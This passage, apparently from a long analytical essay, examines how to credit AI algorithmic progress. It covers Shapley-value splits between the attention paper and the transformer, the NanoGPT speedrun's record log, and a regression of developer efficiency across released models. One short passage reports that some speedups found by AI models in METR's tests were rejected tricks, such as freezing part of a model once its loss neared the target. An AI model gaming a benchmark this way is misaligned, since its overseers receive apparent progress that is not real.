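Crediting inventions in historical order has the opposite effect when the newer invention builds on the older one. With the hypothetical 4× gain, attention would get only the 1.39 it was worth by itself and the transformer would get everything the combination added, so the academic share would be 17% instead of 45%. Neither method is obviously right. The historical order gives Google all the credit for seeing what attention could do, while the ordinary Shapley value divides that credit with the people who made it possible.

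The formula is also hard to apply in practice because it needs a value for every combination, including ones nobody has built. Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026) point out in *From Citations to Contributions* that applying it to research articles would require versions of each paper written without some of its references. They instead had a language model estimate how much each part of a paper, and each work it cites, contributed to the whole. They then passed credit back along chains of citations.

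In a test on 17 connected papers, where each paper passed part of its credit to the papers it cited, the attention paper received 47.5% of the influence that papers had on each other, and the transformer paper received 12.2%. Counting citations reverses the order, because six of the papers cited the transformer paper and only three cited the attention paper. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that adding or removing papers would change the percentages. The percentages also don't measure how much compute each paper saved.

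### Simultaneous discovery

A month after the attention paper, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) at Google DeepMind published a similar mechanism in *Neural Turing Machines*. They connected a neural network to an external memory and trained it to perform simple procedures such as copying and sorting. The network reads the memory by taking a weighted average of its contents, the same basic operation that the Montreal group used for translation.

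However, the two discoveries may not have been fully independent. Graves and colleagues cite the Montreal attention paper as an important precursor, alongside Graves's own 2013 work on handwriting. According to Turing Post, Bahdanau says the Montreal group developed its mechanism without influence from DeepMind's. The records therefore support Montreal's independence better than DeepMind's. Still, Graves had been working on attention before the Montreal paper, so DeepMind might well have reached the idea without it.

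Memory Networks, another model from 2014, are a weaker example. *Working Memory Networks* (2018) explains that the original version selected specific memories and needed training data that identified which ones to use. A 2015 successor added weighted averaging.

Jürgen Schmidhuber has a much older claim. In the early 1990s he described a related technique, fast weight programmers, which researchers showed in 2021 to be equivalent to a simplified form of the transformer's attention. Turing Post found no evidence that his work influenced the Montreal group. A strict first-publication rule might still credit him, depending on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same invention.

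The Shapley value can take duplicate discoveries into account. Suppose the three contributions are Montreal's attention, DeepMind's version, and the rest of the transformer's design. The design needs either form of attention, and neither form is worth anything without the design. The three can be added in six possible orders. The design completes the combination in four of them, and each form of attention does in one. Montreal's share of the transformer therefore falls from a half to a sixth, and the academic share of the total falls from 36% to 12%.

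Whether DeepMind belongs in the calculation is disputable. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that, under the four conditions, credit cannot depend on other ways of reaching the same result. If the transformer's inventors actually built on Montreal's mechanism, DeepMind's version contributed nothing to what they made, and Montreal keeps its half. The four conditions don't determine how to define each group's value, however, so an analyst can still define it as what the group *could* have produced, which would bring DeepMind back into the calculation.

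### What would be lost without a source

Many people would say that a source's contribution is what the world would lack without it. In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere (2019) defines this as the value of the world with the contributor minus its value without them, and argues that the Shapley value works better when several parties are involved. The table applies both methods and two simpler ones to the reconstructed gains.

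| Rule for the transformer's gain | Academic groups | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| All to the organisation that introduced it | 0% | 88% |
| Equal parts by listed affiliation | 9% | 79% |
| Shapley value, no substitute for Montreal's attention | 36% | 52% |
| Shapley value, with DeepMind's version as a substitute | 12% | 76% |
| Loss without the source, no substitute | 72% | 88% |
| Loss without the source, with DeepMind's version as a substitute | 0% | 88% |

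If Montreal's attention had no substitute, removing either the universities or the companies would remove the transformer's entire gain. The calculation would then count that gain twice, and their shares would add up to 160%. If DeepMind's version was a perfect substitute, the calculation gives Montreal no credit, even though the field needed somebody to invent attention. *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in sets of problem-solving programs. When several programs are very similar, removing any one of them does little harm, even though the set needs at least one.

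It is hard to measure a contribution by what would be lost without it, because nobody can rerun 2014 without the Montreal group. In some fields, researchers can at least remove the algorithms. Kotthoff and colleagues applied their method to versions of the sorting algorithm Quicksort and to several years of programming competitions, where the entries can be run and compared. An ablation similarly removes one component from a finished language model, which shows what the component does but not when someone else would have invented it.

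Counterfactual delay measures how much later progress would have come without a given contributor. The reconstruction covers 11 years, or 132 months. If progress had been steady and the absence of the Montreal group had delayed all of it by one month, the loss would be 1/132, or 0.8%, of the logarithmic gain. With a two-year delay, the loss would be 18%. Bahdanau thinks others would soon have found attention anyway, since it was a natural idea that became practical once chips were fast enough. His opinion is informed, but DeepMind's paper is better evidence for a short delay, although its citation of the Montreal work weakens that evidence.

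We can also ask what developers would have used without Google's transformer. The 352× gain is relative to an older recurrent network, but newer alternatives were available in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues compared the transformer with one of them, ConvS2S, a translation model based on convolution that also used attention. In English-to-German translation, the smaller transformer scored higher than ConvS2S with about a third of the training compute, which implies a gain of at least 2.9×. In English-to-French, the larger transformer scored higher with less than a sixth of the compute, which implies a gain of at least 6.5×. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 77× for the compute levels of 2017. These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different tasks, but they suggest that the immediate loss without Google could have been much smaller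 than the gain over an LSTM. How well ConvS2S would have scaled to the budgets of 2023 is unknown.

### Choosing a rule for the question

For historical credit, such as a prize or a comparison of institutions, the most suitable rule is a Shapley value based on the work the inventors actually used. It gives credit to both the people who supplied an essential idea and those who made it work, and the shares add up to 100%. The shares will often be rough estimates, so an analyst should publish a range. First publication is a reasonable shortcut only for inventions with a single clear origin.

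A funder deciding what to support next should care more about what its money would change than about how credit would be divided. Suppose companies have already paid for large training runs. One grant would produce a method worth 10 units, but only when used in those runs, while another would produce 7 units by itself. The Shapley value credits the first grant with 5 units and the second with 7. Since the runs are already funded, the first grant would add all 10 units, so the funder should compare 10 with 7.

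Rules for dividing credit for past work can also create bad incentives. Suppose a company can use either its own method, worth 1 unit, or a university's method, worth 10 units, to which the company would add nothing. Under the Shapley value, the company earns 1 unit of credit for choosing the worse method and none for choosing the better one. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that every rule that meets the fairness conditions has this conflict. Giving an equal share to everyone who could have contributed to any version removes the conflict, but it also gives people credit for work that nobody used.

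Forecasters need to estimate how much later inventions would have arrived without a given group, along with the compute-equivalent gains from those inventions at the scale of future training runs. An academic share of 36% does not mean that progress would have been 36% slower without universities. The loss would have been small if a company would have found the attention mechanism a month later, but it could have been much larger than one would infer from counting inventions if companies also depended on universities to train the people who found it.

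## What an open-source project's own record shows

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, has a log of every improvement, so an analyst can trace methods that never appeared in a paper. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors made training 31 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, ideas copied from elsewhere account for about 55% of the gain, adaptations of existing ideas for 32%, and ideas invented in the project for 14%. The 14% does not include the later benefits of Muon, an optimiser that came out of the speedrun and that companies now use to train far larger models.

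### The task and the public log

In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contributors train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss falls to 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Jordan chose this target to match Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes to train. Contributors can change the architecture, the optimiser and the software, but not the text. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target (p < 0.01).

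The log lists each record's time, date, description and contributors. All of the first 21 entries except Muon's also link to the output of a training run.

The speedrun measures time, so a faster way to do the same calculation can set a record without any compute-equivalent gain. Hans Gundlach estimates that faster execution contributed a factor of only about 1.1 to the speedup and that nearly all the rest came from using fewer operations. Karpathy's code already ran very efficiently when the competition began.

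The rules also affect what counts as progress. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one contributor finished in 2.77 minutes with a better tokeniser, but the run did not count because the rules fix the tokens. Soon afterwards, Jordan banned a compiler setting and began timing ten previously untimed training steps. The time for the same record rose from 176 to 179.8 seconds, a 2.2% change that was larger than the improvement in most later records.

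### Imported, adapted and invented ideas

In April 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a classification of 77 records by 36 contributors. A METR researcher went through the code changes with the help of an AI coding tool and judged where the idea behind each record came from.

| Origin | Example | Speedup | Share of the logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported with little change | Flash Attention 3, a library for computing attention faster | 6.7× | 55% |
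| Adapted from existing work | Skip connections in a pattern from image models | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | Muon | 1.6× | 14% |

The natural logarithms of the three speedups are 1.90, 1.10 and 0.47. Dividing each by their sum, 3.47, gives the shares, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Changes it considered shallow or moderate produced about 21× of the 31× speedup, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. In record 12, for example, a contributor switched to FlexAttention, a new feature of the PyTorch library, and training time fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. This was a 1.43× speedup, compared with 1.26× for the record that introduced Muon. FlexAttention is sophisticated, but its developers did most of the work on it outside the speedrun.

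METR recorded only whether an idea came from outside the project, so the 55% doesn't show how much came from companies or universities. Some of the outside ideas came from companies, including a method of limiting the model's output scores and a pattern of short and long attention windows, both taken from Google's Gemma 2. To divide the 55% by sector, an analyst would have to trace every technique to its first paper, as Barnett did for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

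The line between adaptation and invention is also uncertain. METR found only one invention, Muon, among the first 20 records. Records 4 and 6, which improved Muon and spread its extra work across the eight chips, must therefore count as imported or adapted, even though they developed the project's own idea. Moving them to the invented group would raise that group's speedup from 1.6× to about 2.1× and its share from 14% to 21%.

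Invention became more important after contributors had used the most obvious outside ideas. The first 20 records made training 15 times faster by January 2025, and Muon accounted for about 9% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The next 57 records made training about 2.1 times faster again. METR classed a third of those 57 records as inventions, and these inventions account for roughly a third of the later gain.

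### Muon and its value outside the speedrun

Many of a model's parameters are arranged in large matrices. Optimisers usually update a matrix much more strongly in some directions than in others, and Muon makes the strengths more equal.

1. It combines the current gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way) with recent ones to get a matrix G.
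2. In theory, G can be split into three parts, G = USVᵀ. U and V contain directions, and S contains the strength of the update in each direction.
3. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which makes every strength close to 1.

Splitting G exactly would take too long, so Muon scales it down and applies a short formula five times. The formula changes each strength s as follows:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

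Two strengths that start at 0.5 and 0.1 are about 0.77 and 0.71 after five rounds. Jordan reports that Muon needs about a third less training data than Adam in the speedrun and adds less than 2% to the running time.

METR counts Muon as an invention of the speedrun, but some of the work behind it came from elsewhere. Jordan worked out many of the details in an earlier competition on image recognition. The idea of using this type of formula came from a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse of MIT, and Bernstein shares the credit for the record. Their paper analysed Shampoo, an optimiser that Google researchers had introduced in 2018. An analyst who traced the idea back to Shampoo would have to divide the credit among an open-source project, a university and a company.

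According to METR, Chinese companies later used Muon to train two large open-weight models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The 1.6× figure doesn't reflect this adoption, because it covers only the time that inventions saved in the speedrun. Muon's own record, which cut training from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, accounts for about half of the figure on a logarithmic scale.

A small percentage reduction in the compute needed for a large training run can far exceed the compute used in the entire speedrun. By the usual formula, a record run from January 2025 used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If Muon made a 10²⁴ FLOP run only 1.1× more efficient, matching the result without it would take another 10²³ FLOP, enough for about 180,000 such record runs.

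Muon's gain at that scale is uncertain, because studies by Wen and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues reached different conclusions about whether the advantage of such optimisers shrinks as models grow. Adoption by two companies shows that their engineers thought Muon was worth using, but not how much compute it saved. The companies deserve some credit for showing that it works in large runs.

### The pace and cost of improvement

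A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5× per year. This greatly overstates the pace of discovery, because contributors spent the first months adding methods that other researchers had developed over several years. From January 2025 to March 2026, after contributors had added most of these methods, the rate was about 1.9× per year.

Progress since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019 looks similar. METR reports that Gundlach and Parker Whitfill independently estimated the yearly reduction in operations at about 1.6× to 1.7×, which compounds to between 27× and 41× over seven years.

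Their other totals measure different things. Whitfill estimates that training a GPT-2-level model has become 707 times faster on the same hardware, including gains from lower-precision arithmetic and FlashAttention. Gundlach estimates that the cost has fallen about 75-fold. A July 2026 METR study describes a figure of about 700× as a reduction in compute. If that figure is Whitfill's, much of it comes from performing operations faster, which most studies would not count as algorithmic progress.

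The July study also estimates how much human work the speedrun took. METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These took about 142 hours and reduced training time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR then had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion, and raised the estimates by 58% because the model's estimates for the six known records were too low.

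Each further 1% improvement took an estimated 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR puts the total up to April 2026 at 1,650 hours, less than a year of full-time work for one person. The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly steady as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

These figures leave out a lot of work. One of the two contributors spent around 500 additional hours thinking about ideas and discussing them with others, equal to almost a third of the estimated total for everyone. Both spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days to find one successful change to the attention mechanism, and the public log contains only that change.

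METR's estimates suggest that an invented improvement takes about eight times as much work per 1% as an imported one. This is partly because someone else has already done the research behind an imported idea. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since most imports came early, when each 1% cost about $200. Imported ideas had no such advantage in the interviews, where three records inspired by outside papers took about 17 hours per 1%, compared with 13 hours for the other three.

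Compute was a minor cost. Each of the two contributors had spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and they ran most of their experiments on a single chip. One told METR that ideas were the bottleneck. At this scale, people without a company's computing budget can discover useful methods.

### Records credited to AI agents

By April 2026, four records named an AI agent as well as a person. The agents came from Hiverge AI, Intology, Aster Lab and Dualverse AI. They made training code run faster, improved how data moved through the chips and adjusted training schedules. Dualverse's agent also found that one setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months.

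The four improvements together cut training time by about 4%, according to the record times listed in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). That is about 1% of the logarithmic speedup since May 2024, or 5% of the speedup after the first 20 records. METR considered none of the four deep, but found them similar to recent human contributions. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed or how much people guided the agents.

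In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that an automated research system had reduced the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Brunborg's list of records has no entry at 77.5 seconds, so this improvement may not have become an official record. The list also doesn't show whether contributors used agents for the later records.

METR tested six models, giving each up to $10,000 for computing and model use. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made the speedrun's training about 1.5% and 1% faster, respectively. The maintainer judged that only about 60% and 50% of these gains were worth adding to the code. The rest included tricks such as freezing part of the model being trained when its loss came within about 0.001 of the target.

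Agents have done better in a separate version of the competition, which allows changes only to the optimiser, starting values and training settings, and counts training steps instead of time. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. The company's agents needed about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours to achieve this. By August, an entry awaiting approval had reached 2,600 steps, and Prime Intellect treats this as the human record.

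### How far the gains carry over

Methods that help a small model may not help a large one. Jordan tested this in October 2024 by applying the speedrun's methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for $233, a 2.5× reduction from the $576 that Karpathy's version cost.

At the original size, the speedrun code from the same date was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. About 70% of the gain, measured on a log scale, therefore remained in a model 12 times larger, although the two comparisons use different tests. This is encouraging, but Kimi K2 and similar models are hundreds of times larger still.

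Jordan accepts that some of the methods probably won't scale and gives the limit on output scores as an example. But that method came from Gemma 2, a larger model in which it had already been useful. Even the founder's informed guess is therefore unreliable for deciding which records deserve credit for general progress.

Some improvements depend closely on the test. During evaluation, contributors have let the model see more surrounding text than it saw in training and have blocked impossible continuations of tokens. They have also adjusted a memory limit to match the lengths of FineWeb documents. The rules allow these changes, but a developer with other data or another goal may gain nothing from them.

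Brunborg's October 2026 result is a much larger example. The CPUs had been mostly idle during training, so Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as extra input and learns how much weight to give them. Training time fell from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a greater proportional reduction than all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined.

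The hints work especially well on repeated text, such as passages from the Bible and *Moby-Dick*. On several such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the total gain comes from more ordinary phrases. Still, a model can reach the target average loss of 3.28 partly by looking up text, so it may not have the same abilities as a GPT-2 model with the same loss.

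This result could also greatly change the provenance shares. Going from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds is a speedup of about 400×, and the hints account for 30% of it on a logarithmic scale. Inventions produced at least 38% of the total if the hints count as an invention, but the share could be as low as 8% if they count as an adaptation of older methods for looking up text. The exact figure depends on the records after March 2026, which METR's classification does not cover.

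### Libraries, datasets and long-context methods

A competition credits the person who sets a record, but some of the most useful open-source work makes records possible for everyone. Upgrading PyTorch reduced training time by 8% in October 2024 and by a further 2.4% with a version from July 2025, though another upgrade between those two made training slightly slower. The log lists the contributor who installed the new version but not the many people who wrote it, some of them employees of Meta, where PyTorch began.

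Datasets get no credit in the speedrun, because every contributor has to use the same text. FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024, can affect the 31× gain only by making some methods work better than others. Gundlach suggests that counting better data, and better use of it, would raise the gain since GPT-2 from about 30× to 300×, with data accounting for 40% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach considers the figure hard to interpret, because it rests mainly on anecdotes about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

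Methods for handling long texts can also be worth more than their effect on the record. YaRN, a method from 2023, extends the length of text that a model can process. In 2025, a speedrun contributor adapted it for use during training and reduced the time by 2.2%, from 163 to 159.4 seconds. DeepSeek used YaRN for its original purpose in DeepSeek-V3. The speedrun cannot measure the benefit of processing longer texts, because a model can reach the target loss without being able to work with long documents.

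### Whether open release helps other researchers

Open-source work could contribute more through what other people build with it than through its own inventions. Prime Intellect's experiments with AI agents as researchers provide some evidence. In May 2026, the agents could read code that people had submitted to the speedrun, and their best result used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon from one of those submissions. Claude Code found it only after a restart, when it downloaded the latest code, so its progress depended partly on when it looked at other people's work.

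In another phase, Prime Intellect told the agents to test only new ideas, and they failed to improve on the baseline. This suggests that the agents relied heavily on public work. But the task was also harder, so the result does not isolate the effect of open release.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, later tested 18 models without internet access. They began at 3,290 steps and tried to approach the 2,600-step record without seeing how others had done it. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps and closing 82% of the gap. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

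The models may have learned those ingredients from their training data. METR found direct evidence of this when it started agents from a November 2024 record. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and then used techniques from later records. Agents without internet access can therefore still benefit from earlier published work. The experiments show that agents reuse open work, but they don't measure how much slower the agents would have been without it.

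Measuring the effect on human researchers would require comparing similar groups with and without access to the same code, models or data. Popularity is a poor substitute. By February 2025, 2,272 GitHub users had starred the speedrun's repository and 241 had made their own copies, but Jordan listed only nine contributors.

Download counts have the same weakness. A researcher who downloads PyTorch and invents a better optimiser adds one to the total, and so does a student who installs it for a class. Automated systems can also download the same file repeatedly. A high count shows that people find a library or model useful, but not who invented its methods or whether the people who downloaded it discovered anything.

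### Who the contributors work for

The speedrun's log lists contributors' account names but not their employers. It credits three early records to Jordan and an account called Grad62304977. Together, those records made training 2.1 times as fast, which is about 22% of the total speedup up to March 2026, measured on a log scale. The log doesn't show whether the person behind the account was a student, a company engineer or someone with no connection to AI research.

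Other information is incomplete. Prime Intellect gave one of METR's two interviewees over $3,000 worth of computing time, so a company supported some of the records without necessarily employing anyone who set them. Another leading contributor in 2025 had a job outside AI and worked on the speedrun in the evenings and at weekends.

METR found that ten of the 38 contributors up to April 2026 accounted for 90% of the speedup. That is few enough for an analyst to solve this problem by asking them where they worked, who paid for their computing time and where they first had each idea.

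## What differences between released models reveal about shared and private methods

Companies often keep their methods private, but analysts can compare their released models. If two models came out at about the same time and used the same training compute, a large gap between their scores must come from other differences, such as better methods or data. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson applied this reasoning to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated that shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient, and that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. The largest developer advantages probably come largely from distillation and synthetic data, which use compute that the researchers did not count.

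### How the regression works

Mertens and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and adjusted them so that random guessing would score zero. Because no model can score above 100%, they converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of about 1, and 88% has log-odds of about 2. They then fitted this equation:

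Y = β₀ + β_c · log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

- Y is the log-odds of the model's score, and β₀ is a constant.
- c is training compute, calculated as 6ND. The estimate of β_c is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79.
- δ_t is the effect of the release period and represents shared progress. The periods are October 2022 to September 2023 (the baseline), October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025.
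- ν_j is the effect of the developer and represents developer-specific efficiency. Ten major companies each have their own effect. All other developers fall into three groups by the average compute of their models, and the group with the least compute is the baseline.
- ε is whatever remains, which the study treats as the efficiency of the individual model.

Trend estimates usually assume that all developers are equally efficient at a given date, so the developer term is the main addition here.

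Any of these effects can be expressed as a compute factor, M, the multiple of compute that would raise the log-odds by the same amount. For a period effect, β_c · log₁₀(M) = δ_t, so M = 10^(δ_t/β_c). With δ_t = 0.692 for the last period and β_c = 0.789, M is 10^0.877, or about 7.5. A developer using typical methods from the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model from the last.

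Small errors in β_c have a large effect on this result, because β_c is in the exponent. The same period effect would give a factor of about 5 if the true β_c were one standard error (0.192) higher than the estimate, and about 14 if it were one standard error lower.

Mertens and colleagues also used the Shapley value to divide the variation in scores among the terms. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, periods and developers together explain 21%, and the remaining 47% is model-specific. In narrower samples of major companies' models, the developer share reaches 34%, while the period share never exceeds 10%.

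These shares describe differences between models, not progress over time. If every developer doubled its efficiency overnight, progress would be large, but models released in the same month would differ from each other as much as before.

### How stable the estimate of shared progress is

The 7.5× figure changes a great deal with the choice of models. The other factors in this table follow from the published coefficients.

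| Sample | Models | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Effect of the last period | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5× |
| Ten major companies | 122 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.2× |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 1.7× |
| Their larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 51× |

The period effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero for the major companies as a whole and for their smaller models. The 51× for larger models is high mainly because extra compute raised their scores less, so a given improvement in score corresponds to more compute. With only 61 models, it would be unwise to rely on that number, but the range from 1.7× to 51× shows that 7.5× is not a stable property of the field.

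The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so 7.5× is roughly 3.5× per year, close to the 3× per year that Ho and colleagues estimated from losses on fixed texts. Strangely, though, the effect is 0.70 for the middle period and 0.69 for the last, so all the shared progress appears around the end of 2023 and none afterwards.

One possible reason is that developers began preparing their models for this kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. They chose that date because technical reports began in late 2023 to mention practices such as adding questions and instructions to the pretraining data. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU (the older version of MMLU-Pro) and 19 points higher on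 GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, either about 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions or 200 million tokens of mathematics. This took very little compute, yet the newer models' advantage disappeared on both tests. The newer models also had no significant advantage on MMLU when the researchers used the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer, instead of having it choose from a list. The newer models had apparently improved at answering multiple-choice questions without gaining much knowledge.

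The same adjustment removed most of the apparent difference between developers. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked more efficient than Llama 2 and Pythia, an older open model family. After equal additional training, the three families followed nearly the same trend.

The evidence is weaker for the tests that Mertens and colleagues used. Practice reduced the advantage of newer models by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on MATH Level 5, which contains hard competition problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice material was a poor match for MMLU-Pro, because most of its questions had four options and MMLU-Pro's have ten. When they removed six wrong answers from each MMLU-Pro question, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Test preparation therefore probably explains some of the 7.5×, but the share could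 be anywhere from a fifth to most of it.

### Microsoft at 60.5× and DeepSeek at 2.3×

All ten major companies have a higher estimated efficiency than small developers, though for several of them the difference could be due to chance.

| Company | Compute factor relative to small developers | Statistically significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5× | Yes |
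| 01.AI | 23× | Yes |
| xAI | 13× | No |
| OpenAI | 10× | No |
| Anthropic | 9× | No |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7× | Yes |
| Google | 6× | Yes |
| Meta | 5× | No |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | No |

There are good reasons to doubt the estimate that Microsoft was about 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek, a company well known for training strong models cheaply.

Microsoft's best-known models from these years were the small Phi models, which were trained largely on text generated by other language models. Graphcore, a chip company, describes Phi-4 as an example of using compute to generate training data. The formula 6ND includes the compute used to train on this text but not the compute used to generate it.

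The missing compute can be large. Training a model with 4 billion parameters takes about 24 billion operations per token. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or about 400 billion for a 200-billion-parameter model. If the smaller model trains on each token once, generating the text takes about 17 times as much compute as training on it, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

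For DeepSeek, the error is in the opposite direction. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025). Only the active parameters are used to process each token, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues list 10^25.8 FLOP, which is about 18 times too high and matches the calculation with all 671 billion parameters.

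An overestimate of compute makes a developer look less efficient than it is. If the study counted all of DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models this way, the company's true factor would be higher than 2.3×. It would still be below about 41× (2.3 × 18), because DeepSeek also released ordinary models, which the error does not affect.

Microsoft's advantage also almost disappears in larger models. Microsoft is about 20 times as efficient as DeepSeek in the regression on major companies' smaller models, but only 1.3 times as efficient in the regression on their larger ones. This fits the explanation that Microsoft had found a very good way to train small models with help from larger ones, not a method that made all training 60 times as efficient.

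Nvidia's position is even less stable. It ranks first overall but last among larger models, behind the next company by a factor of about 22,000. No difference in methods could plausibly be that large, so the cause is probably an unusual model or a mistake in the data.

The baseline is also a problem because the sample includes many fine-tuned versions of the same models. In the main data source, a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, 770 entries come from 211 base models. When a small developer fine-tunes one of Meta's models, the study assigns the new model roughly the compute that Meta used for the original. Part of the efficiency attributed to small developers therefore comes from the large companies whose models they modified.

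### Differences between models from the same company

Models from the same company also differ greatly in efficiency. Among the ten major companies, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after accounting for developer, period and compute.

Mertens and colleagues suggest that the spread among a company's own models could reflect experimentation, fine-tuning and specialisation. For example, a company may build a model for programming and not care how it does on a test of general knowledge. The regression also gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period, so if a company's private methods improved between 2023 and 2025, the improvement would appear as a difference between its models. Errors in the compute estimates also add to the spread.

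The 41× difference makes company averages less informative. We can infer more about a model's efficiency from whether it is general, specialised or distilled from a larger one than from the fact that it came from Google. The difference therefore does not show that the same methods can, by chance, produce models of very different quality.

### Why compute dominates at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period with the best model of the last. They also compared the first model to score at least 15% with the smallest major-company model that later reached that threshold. The table shows how much each component changed the log-odds. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

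| Component | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small models: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer-specific efficiency | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific effects | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Between the two best models, the adjusted score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% while estimated compute grew about 5,000-fold. Compute alone accounts for more than the entire increase in score. Efficiency gains of 7.5× are valuable but small compared with the growth in compute.

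The study's headline figure, that compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance, comes from a different calculation. It attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance level and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These shares depend on the starting point chosen for compute, which has no natural zero on a logarithmic scale. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if compute is counted from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but counting from 10²¹ FLOP would give 62% and 84%.

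The conclusion also depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The study uses 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, about 60 times lower, but labels it a low-precision estimate. When there is too little public information about a model, Epoch AI infers its compute from benchmark scores, and using such estimates in a regression that explains benchmark scores would be circular.

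Hardware estimates provide a more independent check on the study's compute figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The study's figure is 7 to 32 times higher. If the estimated slope stayed the same, using the lower figures would mean that compute accounted for roughly two thirds to nine tenths of the improvement since Llama 2 70B. Shared progress and developer efficiency would also matter.

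The correction changes the conclusion for open-weight models. Mertens and colleagues repeated their comparison without a set of outside estimates for proprietary models, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. Its score of 73.2% is 1.8 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B's, and they attribute 1.5 of this to compute. But DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B if we count only the active parameters. At the same slope, that accounts for less than 0.5, or about a quarter of the improvement. Most of the rest would have to come from better methods and data, including the mixture-of-experts design itself.

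An informal comparison also suggests that developers' methods matter at the frontier. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. MMLU-Pro would not show Sonnet's advantage in coding because it mostly tests knowledge and reasoning.

The results for mathematics are broadly similar. On MATH Level 5, Mertens and colleagues estimate shared progress at 11×, and the gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grows from 41× to 186×. Compute's share of the best model's performance falls slightly over time, from 75% to 73%, instead of rising. They suggest that some developers deliberately worked on mathematical ability. A company can do this by training a model on many worked solutions, which improves the model's maths score much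 more than its performance on other tasks.

### Distillation and the 50-fold saving

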